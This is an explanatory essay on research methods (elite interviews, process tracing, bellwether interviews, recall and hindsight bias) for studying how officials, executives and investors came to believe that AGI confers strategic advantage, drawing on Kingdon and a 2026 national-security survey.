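# Interviews and Oral Histories on Where Officials, Executives and Investors Got Their Views of AGI

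## What does it mean to ask where someone's view of AGI came from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ, and some specialists think the term is too vague to be useful, but most definitions describe a single system that can do across many fields what a capable person can do in one or two. The strategic view of AGI is the belief that AGI, or being first to build it, would give a state or firm a large and lasting advantage. People can believe AGI is coming without holding the strategic view, and vice versa. For example, an official might expect AGI by 2032 but think being first would bring little advantage because every major power would have it within a few months.

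Many officials, executives and investors now hold the strategic view. How they came to hold it is a historical question, and interviews are an obvious way to study it because much persuasion leaves no written record. The origin of the view can't settle whether it is true, but it affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Ten officials who reached the same conclusion give an outsider ten, or nearly ten, pieces of evidence if each worked through the technical evidence, but closer to one if they all heard the conclusion from the same adviser.

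Much of the interest in the question comes from a dispute over whether advocates who warned about AGI also led governments and investors to race to build it. Advocates here are people and organizations outside a decision who try to persuade those who make it. AI safety groups, think tanks and AI companies have all warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. That warning also implies that the technology would be enormously powerful, and an audience can accept that it would be powerful while ignoring the danger.

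Several critics trace the belief in AGI to people with something to gain from it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology "prophets" present superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives venture capital a central role. It uses "deep hype" to mean promises of a transformed civilization so far in the future that nobody can check them now, and argues that these promises sustain investment and attention. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues that the fear of AI itself drives decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the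 same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed, and that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried.

Alexander's point about dates is good evidence that the warnings were sincere. It doesn't settle the question about racing, because a sincere warning can persuade an investor to fund a laboratory just as well as a cynical one. Belsunces Gonçalves worked from statements and documents by leading figures in AGI, which establish what those figures told people. Neither kind of evidence shows how listeners were affected, which is what the dispute is about. Listeners who talk about their influences may also be taking a side, since the wider argument over AGI strategy is polarized, according to *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

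### Exposure, adoption, use and influence

The question "where did you get this view?" conflates at least three events: exposure (meeting an idea), adoption (coming to believe it), and use (acting on it or citing it). In an invented example, a philosopher at a conference dinner in 2016 tells a defense ministry official that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. She finds this entertaining and forgets most of it. In 2022 a colleague shows her a language model writing working code. She reads about little else for a month, and by the end of the year she believes what the philosopher said. In 2023 she writes a memo asking for money to secure the ministry's supply of chips, citing a think-tank report she first opened that week.

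If an interviewer asks where her view came from, she could honestly name the philosopher, the colleague or the think tank. A researcher who works only from documents will find the memo and credit the think tank, which had no part in convincing her.

The three events need not all happen. An official can cite AGI to win a budget without believing in it, or believe in it for years without ever writing it down. "Adoption" also has a second sense in policy studies, which can cause confusion in an interview. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses the term for the point at which a government selects a proposal and formally makes it public policy. A government can adopt a policy in that sense with the support of people who never shared the belief behind it.

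None of the three dates shows how much difference a source made. Counterfactual influence is the gap between what a person came to believe and what they would have believed without the source. For the dinner in 2016, one could write it like this:

influence = P(she believes by the end of 2023, given the dinner) − P(she believes by the end of 2023, given no dinner)

Suppose the first probability is 0.9. If the progress of language models would probably have convinced her anyway, the second might be 0.8, and the dinner made a difference of 0.1. If the dinner was the reason she took the 2022 demonstration seriously when her colleagues didn't, the second might be 0.3 and the difference 0.6. Her recollection of the dinner could be identical in both cases.

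A source's influence also depends on the deadline chosen. A source that only brought her belief forward by a year had almost no influence on what she thinks in 2026, but it could have decided whether she wrote the memo in 2023. The influence of separate sources also can't simply be added up. If a briefing in March and a book in April would each have convinced her alone, removing either one changes nothing, so each is counted as having no influence, even though she would have remained a skeptic if she had encountered neither. An interviewer should expect this wherever several advocates were working on the same person.

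### Kingdon's regress

The political scientist John Kingdon met a similar difficulty when studying how subjects reach the US government's agenda. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon held 247 interviews with people in and around federal health and transportation policy, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and researchers. The resulting book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), became a standard work on policymaking.

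Kingdon concluded that tracing an initiative to its origin is futile. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he argued that ideas come from many sources and that searching for the first one leads to an infinite regress. For example, the invented defense official heard the idea from a philosopher, who might have taken it from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Good had predecessors too. Even if each of these steps is accurate, none explains why she wrote a memo in 2023 and nobody in her post wrote one in 1966.

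Kingdon therefore asked instead why the idea took hold when it did. He compared a community of policy specialists to the "primeval soup" in which life began. Ideas float about in it, bump into one another and combine. Their supporters spend years "softening up" the community over lunches and through papers, hearings and draft bills, and a few ideas survive. According to *political change part 3* (2008), a set of notes on the book, an idea has to look technically feasible and fit the community's values to survive, and specialists have to expect it to get past later obstacles such as budgets, politicians and public opinion.

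One question about the strategic view of AGI is why officials were more receptive to it in 2022 than in 2016. Possible reasons include visible progress in language models and the rivalry with China, which is also relevant to the US chip export controls.

Kingdon's argument shows that searching for a first origin is futile. It is weaker against a narrower question, such as whether a particular think tank changed a particular official's mind, because answering that doesn't require tracing the idea back indefinitely. Kingdon was also explaining what happens to policy proposals in a whole community, where it may not matter which staffer believed what. The dispute over AGI warnings is partly about responsibility, so it matters who persuaded whom. Still, the idea of softening up describes a role for advocates that a search for origins would miss. The philosopher at the dinner may have made the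 official easier to convince six years later, without having come up with the idea or changed anyone's mind that evening.

### Four kinds of interview

The rules of an interview setting affect what people are willing to say about how they came to their views. The table gives the usual rules for each setting, though some interviews depart from them.

| Kind | Purpose | Recording | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
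| Research interview | To answer a researcher's question, often by putting similar questions to many people | Audio or notes, which usually stay with the researcher | By name, by role or anonymous, on terms settled beforehand |
| Archived oral history | To preserve a person's account for later users | A full recording, usually with a transcript, in an archive | By name, sometimes with passages closed for a period |
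| Journalist's background interview | To gather facts and leads for a story | Often notes alone, which rarely become public | A general description, such as "a former official" |
| Public podcast | To inform or entertain an audience, and often to promote the guest's work | The conversation itself, public at once, sometimes after editing | By name |

Research interviews on this subject are often elite interviews, in which the researcher chooses people for their part in a decision rather than as a representative sample. Anonymity can help someone still in office speak frankly, but when two articles each quote "a former official" on what persuaded the White House, a reader cannot tell whether they are quoting the same person.

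Anyone can check the words and date of a podcast interview, but the guest knows that colleagues, investors and regulators may be listening. The interview is therefore doubtful evidence of what convinced the guest. It is rather good evidence that the guest used the strategic view, because stating the view in public on a known date is itself a use of it. Oral histories are often recorded years later, when the speaker has less to lose but has also had more time to forget.

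### The 2026 survey of national-security practitioners

A survey can reach more people than most interview projects, and *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports one that comes close to the subject. Its 111 participants were practitioners and experts in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, followed up participants' suggestions of other people, and collected answers between April 30 and July 15. Most participants filled in an online questionnaire of more than 70 questions, while 16 answered in an interview. IST promised all of them confidentiality and offered $150 for a completed survey.

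About 87 percent of the group had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author, said at the launch event that her organization had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

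The questionnaire defined an "AGI-like" system as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The median forecast for the step from an AGI-like system to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen. The median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

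IST highlighted a comparison between the risk people expected and the risk they would accept. Sixty-one percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050 at or above the highest level they thought society should tolerate. But only 56 of the 111 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) described its survey's result on loss of control in three different ways. The full report gives 33 percent as a median probability. *AI and the Future of National Security*, the web page that summarizes the results, instead presents 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected the scenario within ten years. At the launch, Mauro records, the lead author said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control in that time, which a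 median of 33 percent does not support. An official who read the report, one who read the web page and one who watched the launch could all truthfully name the same survey as their source and hold three different beliefs.

None of the 58 findings that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present concerns where respondents got their views. They describe a questionnaire covering background, use of AI, forecasts, risks and policy preferences, and mention no question about sources. They do not reprint the questionnaire, so it may have included one they did not report. The closest material is in the open-ended comments, where some respondents wrote that a lack of technical expertise in government leaves policymakers reliant on what companies tell them, and a few accused companies of manipulating the definition of AGI to attract investment. These comments are about how other people came to their beliefs,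 not how the respondents came to their own.

The respondents' median forecast of 2032 for AGI could have come from independent judgment or from adopting other people's views. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and they take the overlap as a sign that progress is now large enough for different groups to see it independently. But nearly all the respondents work on AI in some way, and many could have read the professionals' forecasts. The recruitment method makes it harder to tell which happened, since people who belong to the same networks and recommend one another may also share briefings and reading lists.

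A single round of questions also cannot show a view changing. Kingdon repeated his interviews over four years and could watch topics gain and lose attention, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) questioned its respondents once, during a few unusual months. In the IST press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author said that many respondents had needed to update their own predictions in the last few months. By that account, they had recently adopted their views, or at least revised them, but the published results do not connect the change to any particular source.

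Adding a question such as "who or what most influenced your view of AGI?" would help somewhat. But many respondents would give the first name that came to mind, which might belong to the exposure, the adoption or the use, and none could observe what they would have believed without that influence. Because IST keeps the answers confidential, outside researchers also cannot compare any one person's answer with that person's emails or speeches from the time.

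## Who should be interviewed, and how should the questions be put?

Whom to interview depends on what the interviews are for. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to describe the opinions of a professional group, so its 2026 survey needed many respondents. But if the aim is to explain how one ministry came to act on the strategic view of AGI, perhaps eight people know what happened, and interviewing two of them would be more useful than interviewing a hundred others.

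Researchers often explain a single case through process tracing. They set out the steps by which a cause could have led to an outcome, then look for the evidence each step should have left. For example, if a think tank persuaded a defense ministry to secure its supply of chips, someone from the think tank must have reached someone in the ministry, that person must have come to believe the argument, and the belief must have affected what the ministry did. Calendars and memos can document the meeting and the decision, but the change of mind in between often leaves no written trace, so the researcher has to ask about it.

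*Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (Tansey, 2007) argues that process tracing calls for non-probability sampling, in which researchers choose interviewees deliberately rather than at random. Random samples help researchers generalize to a population, but the aim here is to reconstruct one decision, and a random draw from a ministry's staff would probably miss the few people who made it. *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, 2024) also puts the relevance of interviewees ahead of their number. It objects to treating a large sample as a sign of quality, as the journal *Gender & Society* seemed to do when it warned authors that it would scrutinize interview-only papers with fewer than 35 interviewees.

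### Building the list

The list of interviewees should start from a dated decision, such as the invented defense official's 2023 memo asking for money to secure chips. The researcher writes down everyone who took part in the decision, including whoever asked for the memo, commented on drafts, signed it or found the money. Each of them can then name others. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo note that Tansey recommended choosing people both by position and by reputation among those involved.

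Choosing interviewees by position alone can mislead, because a senior official may have had no part in the decision being studied. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give the example of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis, who took no part in the highest-level deliberations about putting missiles in Cuba and learned about the missiles only after the United States had found them. Similarly, a ministry's chief AI adviser might have heard about the chip memo only after the minister approved it.

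Junior staff are worth interviewing because they often sit through the briefings and write the first drafts. Evans writes in *Elite Interviewing*, a guide for students at the College of William & Mary, that they are also easier to reach. They may be franker too. For *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, Solarino and Aguinis (2020) collected advice from 37 researchers who had published interviews with business leaders. One found it easier to get honest answers from managers just below the top and from executives who had retired or left.

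Researchers should also interview the advocates. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe Löblová's study of how expert communities influence policy, in which interviews with both the experts and the decision-makers revealed dinner parties and informal meetings that did not appear in the written sources.

Opponents of the decision are useful to interview because they may remember arguments that the winners have no reason to bring up. Testing a rival explanation can also require interviewing different people. If the ministry wanted chips mainly because it feared a war over Taiwan, the people who know this may work on Asian security and have never attended a meeting about AI. If the researcher interviewed only people connected with AI, the Taiwan explanation would find little support simply because those people were left out.

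### Why the convinced are not enough

A researcher would first find people like Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now speaks publicly on AGI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to an audience that included AI researchers, Beall (2025) called AGI perhaps the defining challenge of the era and said that the United States might have only three years before it arrives. Beall also recalled watching a New Year speech by Xi Jinping in 2018 from a Pentagon office and noticing Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* on the shelf behind Xi, which Beall took as a clear sign of the stakes. This would be a good lead for an interviewer, but it concerns China's interest in AI, and Beall did not say in the talk when or how he came to expect AGI.

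An interview could ask about that. But even fifty interviews with people like Beall could not show what persuades officials, because those who talk most readily about AGI are often the ones who already believe in it. To see why, suppose that 20 officials in a department hold the strategic view, and that 10 of them once attended a briefing by an AI safety group. An interviewer who speaks only to these 20 will hear about the briefing from half of them, and it will seem important. Whether it was depends on everyone else:

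| Attended the briefing | Convinced among them | Did not attend | Convinced among them | What the rates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (50%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | The briefing persuaded people |
| 40 | 10 (25%) | 40 | 10 (25%) | It made no difference |
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | It may have put people off |

The interviews with the 20 believers would be identical in all three cases. Even the full table wouldn't prove that the briefing caused anything, since officials who were already interested in AI would have been more likely to attend. But the researcher could then ask the people who rejected the briefing what they thought was wrong with it, and whether they had also seen the things that convinced their colleagues. If most of them had seen the same demonstration of a language model, the demonstration probably doesn't fully explain why their colleagues were convinced.

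Guidelines for evaluating public programs include similar advice. *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods* (Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt, 2025) suggests choosing both successes and failures when it is unclear which circumstances matter, and comparing them. The failures are harder to recruit here, because someone who attended a briefing on AGI and thought it was silly has little reason to spend half an hour discussing it. Recruiting from an attendance list should therefore produce a better sample than asking for volunteers.

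Beall said in his talk that many people in Washington are unaware that AGI could come soon, or discount the possibility. He also said that many people, including some in the room, had until recently thought it dangerous to raise AGI with Washington at all, in case doing so accelerated the risks. If that is right, there should be officials whom advocates deliberately avoided for years. Any of them who held the strategic view during that time must have got it from another source, so interviewing them would provide a valuable comparison.

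### The bellwether method

Evaluators of advocacy campaigns use the bellwether method to find out whether an idea has spread beyond its enthusiasts. They interview bellwethers, influential people whose jobs require them to follow a broad range of policy issues. The Harvard Family Research Project devised the method to evaluate a David and Lucile Packard Foundation program that promoted universal preschool in California. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* divides the method into five steps: choosing the categories of people, choosing the individuals, setting up the interviews, conducting them and analyzing the answers.

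Unlike in ordinary interviewing, at least half the sample should have no special connection to the issue, and nobody should learn the exact topic in advance. According to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, the Californian interviewees came from six groups: policymakers, advocates, think tanks and universities, the media, business, and funders. They knew only that the interview would be about education policy for children. The interviewer first asked which three issues of any kind topped the state's agenda, so that anyone who named preschool did so unprompted. The interviewer later asked directly about preschool, including who its main supporters and opponents were and how likely it was to become policy within five years.

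The project interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. A rise in mentions of preschool between the two rounds could show that the issue was gaining ground, but the second round added about 30 local figures, so a fair comparison would leave them out. The invitation to discuss children's education might also have brought preschool to mind. Evaluators writing on AEA365, an evaluation blog, gave interviewees less of a hint when studying campaigns on library funding and education reform, telling them only that they would discuss a range of policy issues.

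For AGI, a researcher could invite people to talk about "technology and international affairs" and begin by asking which three developments will most affect the balance of power over the next twenty years. Someone who answers "AI" may be thinking of drones, and someone who answers "AGI" counts as volunteering the strategic view only if they add that being first would bring a lasting advantage. Repeating the interviews every year with the same categories of people would show when the view spread, and among whom.

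Interviewing people with no connection to AGI would be less informative about who spread the idea. Coffman and Reed argue that when people with no connection to an issue know about it, advocacy is a more likely reason than personal experience. This argument is plausible for preschool policy in 2005 but much weaker for AGI in 2026, when anyone can read about the idea in a newspaper or try a capable AI system. Distinctive wording helps somewhat in tracing the source, because an interviewee who repeats an unusual phrase from one think tank's report has probably come across that report or someone who read it.

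Bellwether interviews also don't suit people who took part in a decision. Evans advises that an interview request should make very clear why the researcher needs to speak to that particular person, which is hard to do while hiding the topic. A researcher who has published mostly on AGI also gives the topic away to anyone who looks them up. It makes sense to use bellwether interviews to measure how far the strategic view has spread, and openly described interviews to find out how specific people came to hold it.

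### A model interview

González-Ocantos and Masullo describe an interview that tried to establish whether advocates had changed a powerful person's mind, much as one about AGI would. González-Ocantos wanted to know whether human rights groups had taught Latin American judges the international law that the judges later used in cases of human rights abuse. The interview with one judge began with a general question about the main obstacles to such cases in the 1990s. An answer only about politics would have favored a rival explanation. The second question was about legal training and the legal consensus of the time. The third was "How did you become persuaded of the validity and viability of these arguments?" Only the fourth named a human rights group. According to files González-Ocantos had seen, the judge had attended that group's seminars.

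The judge answered the first question by describing both the lack of usable legal arguments and the groups that supplied them. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo consider this much stronger evidence than the same answer to the fourth question would have been, because the judge made the connection without help.

The same approach could work for the invented defense official, who heard about AGI at a dinner in 2016, saw a colleague's demonstration in 2022 and cited a think-tank report in her 2023 memo. Suppose that the interviewer has the memo and her published career history, but doesn't know about the dinner or the demonstration. The interview could run as follows:

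1. "I have you joining the technology directorate in March 2021. Is that right, and what was your job there?"
2. "When you started, what did you expect AI to be able to do by about 2030?"
3. "How did those expectations change over the next two years, if they did?"
4. "Could you take me through the months before your 2023 memo, starting from when you first thought of writing it?"
5. "Who did you talk to about AI in those months, and what did you read or see? Had you come across any of those ideas before?"
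6. "The memo cites a think-tank report. When did you first open it, and what had you already written by then?"
7. "Some people wanted to secure chips for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as the risk of a war over Taiwan. What part did those reasons play for you?"
8. "Who heard the same arguments as you and disagreed? And what should I have asked about that I didn't?"

The first question only asks her to confirm a date, because Evans advises against spending an interview on publicly available facts. The date also helps her place later events in time. Questions 2 and 3 mention AI but not AGI or its strategic importance, so if she raises either, the questions did not suggest it. Question 3 also allows for the answer that nothing changed.

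Question 4 asks for events in order, and question 5 for the people and texts involved. Camacho Garland and colleagues recommend asking people what they did, and what they intended or perceived at the time, instead of asking for theories about causes. An official can usually say whom she met in February more reliably than what "drove" her thinking. The last part of question 5 is meant to separate exposure from adoption. Without it, no question would reach back before 2021, and she would have little reason to mention the dinner. Question 6 checks the source that a researcher working only from documents would have credited. If she opened the report after writing most of the memo, she used it but it didn't persuade her.

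Question 7 asks about a rival explanation directly, because an interviewee's silence about it would mean little if nobody had asked. Masullo learned this while studying why Colombian villagers organized against armed groups. In the first round of interviews, most villagers mentioned no single event that had triggered the decision, but this was weak evidence that there hadn't been one, because the interview guide had no question about triggers. Masullo went back and asked explicitly, and the villagers who had been present still didn't consider any such event part of their decision. Question 8 helps find people who rejected the case for AGI.

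The researcher built the list of interviewees by working backward from the memo, but asks each of them about events in the order they happened. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo warn that people who have just explained how something ended may adjust their account of how it began to fit. Asking in chronological order only partly prevents this here, since the official will know from the invitation that the memo is the reason for the interview.

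Eight questions are about as many as the time allows. In Evans's experience, 15 minutes is standard for a member of Congress and 30 is a reasonable request for staff. With only 15 minutes, the interviewer could confirm the dates by email and ask questions 3, 5 and 7. Evans also recommends testing the questions on one or two people first. A retired official would be a good choice, because they could point out wording that nobody in a ministry would use.

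### How a leading question manufactures an answer

Suppose the interviewer had instead begun with "Did Bostrom's book influence you?" The official might never have mentioned Bostrom on her own, and "influence" is vague enough to cover reading the book, reading a review of it, or hearing a colleague recommend it. Saying yes is easy and polite, and it makes her sound well read. Once she has said yes, she may look for a way it could be true. The researcher's notes then record that an official credits Bostrom, even though the interviewer brought him up.

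As an invented example, suppose that 90 percent of the officials whom the book influenced would say yes when asked about it directly, but so would 60 percent of the others. A yes is then only 1.5 times as likely from an official the book influenced, so it is weak evidence of influence. Now suppose that 40 percent of the influenced officials, but only 4 percent of the others, would mention the book unprompted when asked what they had read. An unprompted mention is then ten times as likely from an influenced official, which makes it much stronger evidence.

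With the same numbers, a "no" to the leading question is fairly informative, because it is four times as likely from an official the book didn't influence (40 percent) as from one it did (10 percent). Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo similarly argue that when a question practically demands agreement and the interviewee still disagrees, the researcher has a stronger reason to discard the explanation. So the researcher can ask the question about Bostrom at the end of the interview, provided they give little weight to a yes.

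The interview with the judge also contained a leading question. González-Ocantos had planned to mention that other judges felt they were experimenting with the law, and to ask whether this judge agreed. But the open question came first, so the leading one couldn't have prompted the judge's most important answer. A transcript should show whether the interviewer or the interviewee first mentioned each name. The setting can influence even an unprompted answer, since an official who knows that the interviewer studies AI safety groups may mention one to be helpful.

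### Getting in, and whom to see first

Of the 37 researchers who advised Solarino and Aguinis, 78 percent named access to interviewees among their main challenges. The true difficulty could be greater, because Solarino and Aguinis contacted only people who had already published interviews with executives in one of five leading journals, which left out researchers who never gained access. One researcher in the literature they reviewed needed nearly two years of phone calls and meetings with assistants to get interviews with two executives.

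Assistants, schedulers and press officers control much of the access to interviewees, so it helps to win them over. Solarino and Aguinis describe a gatekeeper who, once satisfied with the researcher's answers, contacted around 60 people on the researcher's behalf. But a gatekeeper who helps this much is also choosing the sample. If a researcher asks a company's press office for someone to discuss AGI, the office will probably offer someone who already discusses it in public. It is better to ask for people by name, from the list built around the decision.

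Introductions can cause a similar problem. Evans recommends having someone the interviewee trusts vouch for the researcher, especially with elected officials and people in partisan jobs. In this field, the person best placed to vouch may be an advocate who knows everyone involved. An official who agrees to an interview as a favor to a think tank may be reluctant to say that its briefing made no difference. A former colleague with no stake in the answer would be a safer choice.

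Interviewers need to approach executives and officials somewhat differently. Solarino and Aguinis report that politicians are used to dealing with the public, whereas business leaders are less accountable to it and tend to be more suspicious of questions, partly because an answer could help a competitor. An executive asked when the company started planning for AGI might take it as a question about product plans. A question about a funding round that closed five years ago is less threatening. Officials may be easier to approach, but they aren't necessarily more open. Evans has found that prominent political figures and their staff rarely tell a researcher anything they wouldn't be comfortable telling the press.

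Executives may also give the company's position instead of their own. Some of the researchers who advised Solarino and Aguinis got franker answers over dinner or on a walk than in the office. An interviewer can also attribute a doubt to someone else, for example by asking, "Some reporters wrote that the company talked about AGI mainly to raise money. How would you answer them?" Questions like this should wait until the conversation is going well.

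Methodologists disagree somewhat about the order of interviews. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo suggest interviewing people in the order they took part in events. They cite Kaplan's research on how Colombian communities protected themselves during the civil war. Kaplan interviewed villagers before former fighters, and so knew which protective campaigns to ask the fighters about and could notice what they left out. For AGI, this would mean interviewing a think tank's staff before the officials they briefed. The researcher may then question the officials with the think tank's version of events already in mind, and Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo acknowledge that working in sequence can create blinders.

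Solarino and Aguinis recommend starting with the people most likely to challenge the researcher's assumptions, preferably from outside the researcher's own network. They would leave the most senior people until late in the project, when the researcher knows the subject better. Camacho Garland and colleagues also hold back some of the people they may be able to interview only once. These recommendations are mostly compatible, so a researcher could begin with skeptics and a retired official or two, then ask the advocates whom they briefed and when, then speak to junior staff, and only then approach the minister or chief executive. In practice, researchers have to interview a minister whenever the minister is available.

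### When to stop

A single interview can sometimes be enough to support one step of an explanation. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give an example from Tasha Fairfield's research on a 2005 tax reform in Chile that the right-wing opposition could have blocked. A right-wing deputy told Fairfield that the opposition reluctantly accepted the reform to avoid hurting its presidential candidates among voters who cared about equality. Politicians seldom admit to such a motive, so the statement was strong evidence, and interviewing more deputies from the same side would have added little. If an official who had publicly attacked an AI safety group later admitted that its briefing changed her mind, her statement would be comparable evidence.

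Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point where new interviews only repeat earlier ones. Saturation can come too soon when interviewees recommend one another, because they often think alike. Ten officials who attend the same dinners on AI policy might start repeating each other by about the fourth interview, and the researcher will have learned what that circle believes about itself. Solarino and Aguinis report that 76 percent of their advisers, when they couldn't get the sample they wanted, relied on convenience samples or on snowball samples, in which each interviewee suggests others. They recommend looking for people who might contradict the pattern even after saturation, especially if the sample grew by referral. Here, that could mean interviewing officials from a department that never took AGI seriously, or investors who turned down an AI company.

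Camacho Garland and colleagues use what they call an evidence grid to track what is still missing. It has a column for each step of the explanation and a row for each interview. They fill it in as they go, noting how much each person knew and how likely they were to slant their account. They used one to evaluate a program for migrants returning to their home countries, in which job-agency staff shadowed experienced advisers. A manager who had set up the shadowing described a structured plan, but two staff members who took part remembered little structure. Some months later the evaluators interviewed a newer manager, who had not helped design the program and admitted that the curriculum was still in progress.

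For the chip memo, the columns would be the briefing, the change of mind and the decision. The researcher might have six accounts of the briefing and five of the decision, but only the official's own word for what changed her mind. A seventh account of the briefing would add little. It would be more useful to find the colleague who showed her the language model in 2022 and ask what the official had been saying about AI before that day.

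## How well do people remember what changed their minds?

The colleague is worth finding because the official may misremember her own earlier views. People who have changed their minds often remember having thought roughly what they think now. Psychologists study this recall bias by asking people for an opinion or a forecast, waiting weeks or years, and then asking them what they said the first time.

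Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and none of the studies concerned AGI. Their implications for the testimony of officials, executives and investors are therefore predictions.

### Remembering an old opinion

In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), the political scientist Gregory Markus used an American survey that asked the same people in 1973 and 1982 to rate their attitudes on issues such as legalizing marijuana, equality for women and government aid to minorities. In 1982, interviewers also asked them to recall their 1973 answers. The answers they recalled were closer to their 1982 attitudes than to what they had actually said in 1973.

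The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct a forgotten opinion by starting from their current one and asking whether they are likely to have changed. They often assume they have been stable, so they underestimate how much their views have changed. But people can also overestimate change. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) gave some students a study-skills course. Afterward, these students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students still on the waiting list, who had no reason to think they had improved, did not make this error.

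Ross's theory predicts that different people will make opposite mistakes when they recall their earlier views of AGI. An official who thinks of herself as having always followed technology closely will probably date her belief too early, perhaps to the dinner in 2016. An investor who likes to describe a conversion will probably exaggerate how dismissive he used to be. An interviewer should therefore work out whether a person is describing consistency or change before deciding which way to correct the account.

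Markus's respondents had nine years to forget their earlier views, whereas Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested people minutes after their beliefs had changed. At the start of term, undergraduates rated on a nine-point scale how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams invited back those with fairly definite views on either side. About two months later, these students read a one-sided text of nearly 2,000 words that either supported or opposed their earlier belief. They then stated their current belief and tried to reproduce their answer from the start of term. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117. In the table, 1 is the firmest belief on either side and 5 means unsure.

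| Experiment and text | Belief at start of term | Belief after reading | Start-of-term belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, the views of students who read the opposing text shifted by 1.79 points on average, but their memory of their original views shifted by 1.35 points in the same direction. They were therefore aware of only about a quarter of the change, as were students in the second experiment. Students who remembered the text well were no better at noticing that it had changed their minds.

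These results may exaggerate the problem for officials. Most of the students probably had no children, and Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because they expected people to hold their views on it weakly. An official who has staked a budget on AGI might remember her earlier doubts better. The students also stated their current belief just before recalling the old one, which could have made the two answers more similar. That is another reason to ask about events in chronological order.

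But people who care about a subject don't necessarily remember their earlier views of it accurately. In a German study described in *Learning from the past*, people answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 and again at the end of 2022, when they also tried to recall their first answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how risky they had thought the disease was and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The distortion was especially large among those who considered their vaccination status an important part of who they were. By analogy, people who identify strongly with one side of the dispute over AI risk should give more distorted accounts of their early views than people who don't, such as a civil servant who once handled a memo about chips.

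### Remembering a forecast

Much testimony about AGI concerns what people expected to happen. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, the students unexpectedly had to reproduce their estimates. They also said which outcomes they thought had occurred.

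Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased if more of their errors ran in the expected direction than against it. For events that students believed had happened, 67 percent of students were biased toward remembering their estimates as too high after two weeks, and 84 percent after three to six months. According to the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the data, a student who had given an event a 30 percent chance, and later thought it had happened, would typically remember giving it about 65 percent.

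The students misremembered their expectations much less for events they believed had not happened. Only about 57 percent of students tended to remember expecting these events less than they actually had, and this error was no more common after the longer delay.

An official who is asked in 2026 what she expected of AI in 2019 knows how much it has improved since. Judging by the experiment, she will overstate how likely she thought it was that a language model would soon write working code. She may be less biased about forecasts that failed, such as that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2020. Interviewers would therefore get a fairer picture of how much she foresaw by asking about several forecasts, including some that turned out wrong.

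Hindsight also affects how much credit people give to whatever informed them. A chapter by the analyst Richards Heuer (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) describes an experiment by Fischhoff with about 320 people. One group received factual questions with the correct answers marked and had to respond as they would have without being told. They assigned the correct answers higher probabilities than they plausibly would have otherwise, on 19 of 25 questions in one run and 20 of 25 in another, so they underestimated how much they had learned. Heuer concluded that readers of intelligence reports probably underrate them for the same reason.

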